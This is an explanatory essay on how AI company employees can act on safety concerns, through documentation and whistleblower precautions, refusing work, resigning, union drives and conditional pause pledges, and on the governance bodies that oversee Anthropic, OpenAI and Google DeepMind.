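Specialists generally advise people to see an independent lawyer before disclosing anything outside the company, and preferably before a disagreement turns into a dispute. Nonprofits such as Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project give whistleblowers legal help, and AIWI lets people discuss a concern confidentially or anonymously.

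A case may depend on who knew what and when, so an employee should write down each conversation on the same day, including the date, who was there and what they said. She should also keep her contract, equity agreements and any performance reviews she is allowed to keep. A good review from the month before she raised a concern can help show that later complaints about her performance are a pretext.

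A worker who speaks up should leave confidential technical material on the company's systems. Sending test results to a private email account gives the employer a separate reason to dismiss her, and may be illegal. She can note a document's title, date and location so that a regulator or a court knows what to ask for. Her private notes should also leave out technical secrets, and a lawyer can help her decide what is safe to write down.

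If her job involves outside experts, she should ask for written permission that names the organisation and the subjects she may discuss. After a verbal approval, she can send her manager a short email confirming it. Such a message might have strengthened Korbak's position, though sending one may seem fussy among people who trust each other. She should ask again before answering a question the permission doesn't cover.

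She should contact her lawyer from her own phone or computer, because employers can often monitor company devices. A personal phone isn't completely private either. California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages, but lets them request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. An employee who gets such a request can ask for time to call a lawyer before unlocking anything. She should then turn off automatic deletion and avoid deleting messages herself, since a court may treat this as destroying evidence.

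If the company dismisses her, she should have a lawyer read any severance agreement before she signs it, because she may give up her right to sue in exchange for the payment. She also needs to act quickly, because some federal whistleblower laws allow only 30 days to file a complaint, compared with a year in California.

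## Refusing work, resigning and acting together

Developers who have raised a concern without success can still refuse to do the work. This gives them some power at a frontier AI company, because few people know how to train the most capable models and rival companies compete to hire those who do. But one resignation rarely changes a company's decision, and group opposition can fail too. In 2026, Google and OpenAI both signed military contracts that hundreds of their employees had opposed. Staff have been most successful when many of them acted at once and the company had little to lose by agreeing.

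### When scarce skills give people power

A threat to stop work is stronger if the company needs the work soon and can't easily find someone else to do it. If the company needs the engineer in the invented case to run or approve the missing tests, she may have more leverage in the week before the launch than at any other time. A month later, she would be asking the company to withdraw a product that customers already use.

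Employees also have more influence when many of them act together. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. The staff had jobs waiting for them and the company would have been worth little without them, conditions that hardly ever hold in safety disputes.

The effect of resigning depends on the kind of work a person does. Training may slow down if several researchers who train models leave, but the company may move faster if safety evaluators leave, because fewer people remain to object. An evaluator therefore often has more influence by refusing a specific task, such as approving an inadequate test, than by resigning.

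Employees' leverage seems to be shrinking. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that current and former Google employees blame this on cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry. Companies also hope that AI will replace some of their engineers. Models already do part of the research at frontier companies, so a walkout that would have stopped a project in 2023 might only delay it now.

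### Whether to join, stay or leave

People who work at a frontier AI company despite their doubts usually argue that the important decisions are made there. An insider sees evidence that outsiders don't, and can fix a problem before a model reaches the public. But insiders can't always change the company's decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon, which Google signed anyway.

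Those who refuse such jobs argue that a talented employee helps the company move faster, whatever she intends. Even safety work can have this effect. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which later made ChatGPT good enough to become hugely popular.

A common objection to refusing work is that somebody else would do it. Suppose a company takes three months to replace an engineer who leaves, and her replacement is 90% as productive. Over two years, the company loses about five months of her work, instead of the 24 it would lose if nobody replaced her. Her refusal still has an effect, but a much smaller one than she might imagine.

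However, the same reasoning applies to people who stay. A safety researcher who is just as easy to replace can't claim credit for everything she does at the company either. If experts are scarce across the industry, someone who leaves it slows it more than someone who changes employer, because a company that hires a replacement from a rival leaves the rival short of staff.

The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether such calculations are enough to decide the question. In his 1973 example, George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If he declines, a more enthusiastic candidate will get it. Williams thought George had a special responsibility for what he did himself, which a comparison of outcomes leaves out. Similarly, a developer can accept that her refusal would change little and still not want to build the system.

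80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has recommended some jobs at frontier AI companies, particularly in safety and security, but warns that work which mainly makes models more capable could do serious harm. It also acknowledges that the people it consults disagree about this. Distinguishing between jobs is sensible, but job titles can mislead, and a company can later move someone it hired for safety work to product work.

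Critics think 80,000 Hours has been too willing to send people to AI companies. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, called on it to remove OpenAI from its job board. He argued that no one should recommend OpenAI to newcomers because it had behaved so badly, including over its exit agreements. 80,000 Hours replied that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the employer, and continued to list jobs it thought could improve safety or security. Arnold had a point about newcomers, who have little influence inside a company and may not know its history.

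Pay and friendships can also change what people are prepared to accept. Someone who joins a company to influence it should decide beforehand what would make her leave, write it down and give a copy to a friend outside the industry. She should also save enough money to quit.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first part of a model's training. He resigned on 8 September 2026, after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. The post had more than 150 million views two days later, according to Fortune (2026).

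Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he considered both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also didn't think private companies should make such decisions alone.

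Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. His resignation is therefore good evidence of how one researcher judged the race, but not of misconduct at Anthropic.

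Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones. He thought companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

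Both men could have made the right choice, because they did different jobs. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped adding to the speed he feared. Hubinger works on alignment, which both consider unsolved, and he may not find the same models or computing power elsewhere. But his presence also helps Anthropic's reputation, and better alignment makes its models easier to sell. Whether he does more good inside the company depends on whether the AI race is safer with Anthropic in it, which nobody can test.

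Others who resigned in 2026 differed in how specifically they explained why. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in February that the world was in peril and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't give a reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, left over its contract with the Pentagon and named two uses she thought the company had considered too little. A specific reason like hers is much more useful to outsiders because they can ask the company about those uses.

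It isn't clear that Coxon's departure changed any decision at either company. But he had also asked other researchers not to keep their heads down and, according to Calcalist, to "take this moment to call for different conditions", which would require them to act together.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees demanded that the company cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and promise never to build technology for war. Thousands signed a petition and several resigned. Google first defended the contract, but later decided not to renew it and published principles that ruled out weapons.

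The employees won a limited victory. They stopped their own company from taking part, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Google dropped its weapons pledge in the revision of February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

Employees tried again in April 2026, when they learned that Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". About 600 signed a letter against the deal, and the total later reached roughly a thousand. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal on 27 April while its researchers were still protesting. The company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

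The second protest probably failed for several reasons. It was smaller, and a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues didn't know about the deal. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Refusing also risked more than it had in 2018, when Google stood to lose little more than one contract. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had told its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

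Google still had some limits. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The reviewers may have had more influence than the petitioners because they objected to one project that plainly involved weapons.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

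Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also led employees of its competitors to protest together. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for either purpose, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

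The Decoder counted about 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on, and by 10 March there were almost 900. The signers believed the government was playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that its rivals would yield. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Even someone who doubted that executives would listen had a good reason to sign, because each signature showed people at the other company that they weren't alone.

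The executives made deals anyway. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. After staff protested and some customers boycotted the company, Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Google signed its contract two months later. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against mass surveillance, but that Google's had none and required the company to adjust its safety settings if the government asked.

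The letter's signatories therefore did not get what they asked for, though the wider protest probably helped to improve OpenAI's terms. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's labelling of the company as a "supply-chain risk". A federal appeals court upheld that label in September, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

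### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A petition ends when people stop signing it, but a recognised union gives staff a lasting right to negotiate. In May 2026 employees of Google DeepMind in London asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They would be the first union at a frontier AI company. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, lists their demands:

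- Google should stop the American and Israeli armed forces from using its AI.
- It should restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance.
- It should set up an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Each employee should have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

The often-reported 98% vote in favour included only CWU members at DeepMind. Google pointed out that the workforce as a whole hadn't voted, and said it valued dialogue with employees. The two sides met several times without agreeing. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A CWU official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had also listened to employees who opposed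 a union.

Earlier that month Google had agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. Stan (2026) explains in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces. That right makes it easier for unions to find members but doesn't oblige Google to negotiate with them.

The ballot had not taken place by 1 December. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the union would represent about 1,200 people if more of them voted yes than no, while other reports put the number closer to 1,000. The organisers hoped more than half would vote.

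Winning the ballot wouldn't secure the ethical demands. When the committee orders a British employer to recognise a union, the employer normally has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, so the right to refuse military projects would still need Google's agreement. A union could press for that right more effectively than petitioners could, because it can organise a lawful strike and Google can't just wait for it to lose interest. The right to refuse seems the most achievable of the four demands, since Google could grant it without giving up a contract.

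### Stopping only if others stop

Many researchers who would like the AI race to slow down see no point in stopping alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, proposes a conditional pledge. Each signer would promise to stop improving AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company made the same promise. The post does not specify K or N. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

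The scheme would start with an anonymous survey to find out whether anyone would sign, and on what terms. If enough people were interested, the organisers would build a secure website that checked where each signer worked. It would publish running totals for each company without naming the companies, and release signers' names only if every company reached N.

A simple model described by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978 shows why such a promise could matter. Suppose ten researchers want to stop, but each will do so only after a certain number of the others have. This number is her threshold, and it is 0 for the first researcher, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. A second group is identical, except that the second researcher's threshold is 2 instead of 1.

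| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Day 1 | The person with threshold 0 stops | The person with threshold 0 stops |
| Day 2 | The person with threshold 1 stops | Nobody stops, because only one person has stopped and the rest need at least two |
| Day 10 | All ten have stopped | One has stopped |
| With a conditional pledge | All ten stop together | All ten stop together |

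The two groups have almost the same opinions, yet everyone in one walks out and only one person in the other protests. An observer who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that hardly anyone in the second group was worried. The small number of researchers who have resigned may likewise understate how many are worried.

A conditional pledge avoids this problem because nobody has to go first. If all ten stop together, each sees nine others stop, which is enough even for the person with a threshold of 9. The model depends on people knowing their own thresholds and keeping their word, but some signers might well change their minds once their jobs were at risk.

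The LessWrong version is also more fragile than the example, since every company must reach the same N. If N is 50, and six companies have 200 signers each but the seventh has 40, nobody stops, although 1,240 people were willing to. The post's provisional list of seven companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose employees may face scrutiny from the Chinese government as well as losing their jobs.

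Leaving out the companies that are slightly behind would make the condition easier to meet, but those companies could use the pause to catch up. One commenter estimated that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind the leaders. On that estimate, a pause could work without them for a month or two but not for a year.

### What could go wrong with a pledge

The post's author didn't plan to run the scheme, and nobody seems to have launched it by December 2026. A major obstacle is confirming that signers worked at the companies without alerting their employers. The obvious check is to email their work addresses, but employers may be able to read those messages. Someone would also have to check afterwards that the signers had stopped. Meanwhile, a company could give more of their work to AI agents.

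Many researchers at American companies are foreign citizens. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, has about 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing her job. The most likely sponsor would be a rival AI company, so she might have to choose between returning to the work she had just refused and leaving the country. A fund could replace her lost wages but not her visa. Organisers could offer foreign staff a weaker promise, such as a public statement of support.

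Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, so they generally wouldn't help people who lost their jobs for walking out. American labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even without a union, but it excludes supervisors and gives much weaker protection to protests about what the company makes. It also doesn't usually protect people who refuse part of their work while staying on the payroll, so the option of doing only safety research could be legally riskier than a full walkout.

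British law protects strikers only if their union has held a proper ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. DeepMind's staff might meet the second condition if they demanded the right to refuse projects, but it would be harder to meet if they demanded the cancellation of a military contract.

Competition law is a bigger problem for employers than for employees. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts may treat an agreement between rivals to stop developing products as automatically illegal, like price-fixing. Good intentions may not help, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

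Employees who organise over their own working conditions are exempt from these rules, but they could lose the exemption by working with their employers. A pledge is therefore safer if executives, even sympathetic ones, stay out of it. It is uncertain whether the exemption covers a stoppage meant to slow an entire industry, and the organisers would need a lawyer before collecting names.

### Whether employees should have this power

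Nobody elected the employees of AI companies to make decisions for everyone else. They are unusually well paid, and they disagree with each other. Even the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" disagreed about whether development should ever stop. If a few hundred specialists could halt AI development because they feared it, another few hundred could force a company to drop a safety measure that slowed their research.

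This objection is especially serious for military work, because the Pentagon answers to an elected government and Google's engineers don't. But when employees refuse to build something, the government can still get it elsewhere, as it did after Maven. People in most jobs may quit if they dislike what their employer sells, and AI researchers shouldn't have less freedom because their skills are rare. The objection is stronger when researchers try to stop everyone's work at once.

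The executives who make these decisions now aren't elected either. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that agreeing on restraint is as hard as people usually assume, since several of those in the race say that AI is a huge and imminent danger. If Grace is right, a few executives could do more than thousands of employees, though competition law might get in their way. Pressure from staff could at least make it more awkward for executives not to try.

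Employees have the best case when they ask for something that lets other people decide, such as publishing the terms of a military contract, or when they stop work for a limited time. A conditional pledge to stop work for K months meets that standard if K is fixed in advance. Governments would have that time to act, and the researchers could then return to work whether or not governments had acted.

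## Who controls an AI company's choices

A board of directors oversees the executives who decide whether to train or release a model. In most companies shareholders choose the directors, but Anthropic and OpenAI have given much of that power to bodies that are meant to protect a public purpose. A developer who can't persuade the executives might therefore hope that someone above them will listen. These bodies have strong formal powers, but there is no known case of one blocking a model. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in 2023 when it dismissed the chief executive, but he was back within five days.

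### What a public benefit corporation must weigh

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also name a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, explains that its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose.

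Delaware law, which governs both companies, doesn't specify how much weight directors should give each. They may delay a product for safety or accept a risk for revenue, as long as they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and don't do something that no sensible person would approve.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says Elon Musk offered so much money for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him unfit to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

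Enforcement is weak. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A well-paid engineer might own that much, but she would struggle to prove that no reasonable director could have agreed with the board. The company also largely decides how to measure its success. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) assesses itself against five goals, including that the technical problems of AI safety are solved.

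### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The trust owns a single "Class T" share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management. A trustee who objects to a launch can advise against it, but to stop it, the trust would normally have to persuade the directors or replace them.

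In October 2026 the trust had four members:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, since none of the four trustees made their name in AI safety, although it comes first in Anthropic's list of the expertise trustees should have. They can consult specialists, but may not notice when an executive describes a weak test as adequate.

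The trustees learn about decisions on Risk Reports from the executives who made them, and can ask for an outside review. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice gives the trust time to act through its directors.

The trust hasn't always used its full power to appoint directors. It could fill four of the board's seven seats, but when loops described the board in early October, one of those four had been empty since May. For about five months, the board was therefore split between three of the trust's directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

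### The founders' share

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public offering on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The filing provided for one "Class F" share, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. People who bought shares in the offering split the other 49.9%, however many shares they own.

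A majority of Anthropic's founders decides how their shared block of votes is cast, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That takes four of the seven founders now, and would take two if only three remained. If no majority agrees, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days, and otherwise has no end date.

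Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which wouldn't reduce their voting power. They would still have a strong interest in the share price, because each would keep about $4 billion in shares, by a rough calculation from the figures in Lichtenberg's article and the company's valuation.

Investors without votes can also have influence. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares, but Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A director who wants to delay a model may have to consider how the delay would affect that funding.

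### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's power has no end date, but a large enough majority of shareholders can amend the trust. Lawyers who helped design it described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as "a kind of modest experiment". They let shareholders amend it as a safeguard against the trustees, and the required majority grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful.

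Outsiders couldn't judge how strong this protection was, because the trust agreement wasn't public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the possibility that shareholders could overrule the trustees or abolish the trust. The agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026.

Under the filing for the public offering, employees other than the founders receive "Class E" shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, an employee who sides with the trustees in a safety dispute can help keep them from being overruled. But many employees also own ordinary shares, and a costly delay would make those worth less.

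### OpenAI's foundation and its committees

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors of the company, OpenAI Group, and can remove them at any time. The foundation also received about 26% of the company's shares, and it pays for its charitable work largely from that stake. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, it would lose a lot of money if the company did badly.

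The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the reorganisation. They agreed not to after OpenAI accepted several conditions, including these:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model would otherwise qualify for release.
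- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations because it removes profit from the balance. OpenAI has the same legal form as Anthropic, and its directors have a stricter duty on safety, so it is hard to accept the claim in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that Anthropic's legal form is a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation. The attorneys general can also go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises. No public official has that role for Anthropic's trust, but the company and some of its long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement.

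However, the foundation is supposed to supervise the company, and at the time of the reorganisation nearly every foundation director, including Sam Altman, was also a director of the company. The foundation would therefore depend mostly on the company's own directors to overrule the company's board.

The Safety and Security Committee is more independent. Altman left it in 2024, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had added safeguards. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, so that delay isn't evidence that the committee used its power.

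OpenAI also has a Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues addressed their October letter to the council as well as to the two safety bodies, because they believed all three were responsible for overseeing safety. They didn't describe the council's powers, and its name suggests it can only advise. An employee can reasonably write to the council, but it is unlikely to stop a launch.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

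On 17 November 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors made the decision, as a majority of the six-member board. No investor had a seat on the board or could overrule it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, found out only minutes before the public did.

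The board's position collapsed over the weekend. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. By the following Wednesday, Altman had an agreement to return, and two of the three outside directors were leaving.

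Nobody successfully challenged the board's legal right to dismiss him, but the directors had no way to run the company without its staff. They also explained their decision so briefly that employees had little reason to take their side.

The crisis involved more than a conflict between safety and profit. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. But the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. It also concluded that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

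Toner's account suggests that a board can have full authority over a chief executive and still depend on him to learn what is happening. Few employees would resign over a month's delay to a model, so the staff revolt is less discouraging for safety than it may seem. A committee that can halt one release can use its power more easily than a board whose main power is to dismiss a popular leader. At Anthropic, however, an alliance like the one that restored Altman might not need to threaten to leave if founders and employees can outvote the trust.

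### A lab inside a listed company

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company, and has no trust or foundation above it. Its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each, which have given them just over half of all votes. Alphabet's directors can spend money on safety, since a disaster would hurt shareholders too, but they have to justify the spending as good for the company.

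When Google bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never announced who the members were. DeepMind then spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks.

Alphabet's advertising income makes it easier for its AI developers to survive a delayed model, which is an advantage for safety. But that income doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Google launched Bard quickly after ChatGPT's success, despite two reviewers' objections.

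| Body | Who appoints it | What information it gets | What it can stop | Known use of that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Decisions on Risk Reports; advance notice of some major steps | Usually nothing directly, but it can replace most directors | No known case of stopping a model |
| Anthropic's founders' company | The co-founders are its members | What they learn in their jobs | Most shareholder proposals | None known; the share is new |
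| OpenAI Foundation's board | Its own directors | Much the same as the company's board, because the members overlap | It can replace any company director | Its predecessor dismissed Altman, who then returned |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Through its chair, what the company's directors receive | Any release | The chair wouldn't say |
| OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council | Unclear | Unclear | Probably nothing | None known |
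| Alphabet's board | Shareholders, chiefly the two founders | Mainly what executives report | Any project, by overruling or replacing executives | No known case of stopping a model |

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control. They call it "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The organisers say they singled out Anthropic because it is the only company in the race that presents itself as a safety company.

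More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, and they have little else in common. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They also include Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because of its assumptions about existential risk, and Nate Soares, who thinks AI companies understate that risk.

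*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges. The first is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage. The filing supports this charge. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, describes self-improvement as the core of the business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

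The second charge is that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. That is true, but the signers' claim that it "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, because Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons.

The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, is only partly convincing. In 2024 it asked California to amend a bill, SB 1047, to limit the state's power to act before a disaster. It then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The following year it endorsed SB 53. The Center for AI Safety isn't a neutral judge of this history, since its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047.

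Before the statement appeared, Anthropic had already given its main defence, that less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) replies that anyone who builds superintelligence for that reason also has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. Amodei's calls for slower development and regulation partly meet that duty, as does Anthropic's training delay. But the filing commits Anthropic to much less. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will bring in outside evaluators whether or not others do, but will pace development only if the whole industry does.

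The statement is more persuasive about Anthropic's reputation than about its relative safety. The signers don't compare Anthropic's tests or safeguards with those of OpenAI or Google, so someone deciding where to work can't use the statement to tell which company is the most careful.

### Final hearing or reassurance

Defenders of these structures can point out that a body with real power may change decisions without ever using that power. An executive who knows that a committee can halt a launch has a reason to fix problems beforehand, and the public would never hear about it. This is a serious argument, but the public cannot tell from a committee's silence whether it is effective or has no influence.

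The end of Anthropic's pause commitment is better evidence. The policy then in force required the board to approve any change in consultation with the trust, so the trustees presumably knew the company was about to drop its best-known safety promise, and they didn't prevent it. They may have agreed with the executives' reasons. But an employee who had joined because of that promise got no protection from the trust and no public explanation of how the trustees had weighed the promise.

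These bodies also help companies attract staff, customers and investors, even if they never overrule an executive. For now, they seem to provide mostly reassurance. OpenAI's committee comes closest to offering a final hearing, because it can stop a particular model and a public official can enforce its powers. Kolter could make it more credible by publishing how often it has asked for a delay or extra safeguards, without revealing technical secrets.

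The engineer in the invented case would have different options at each company. At OpenAI, Compliance could refer her report to a board committee, and the Safety and Security Committee could halt the launch even after Altman had approved it. She would need the report to reach Kolter within a week. At Anthropic, the trustees could press the directors to intervene, but replacing directors who refused would probably take too long. At Google DeepMind, she would have to convince the executives or the governance body that reviews safety cases.
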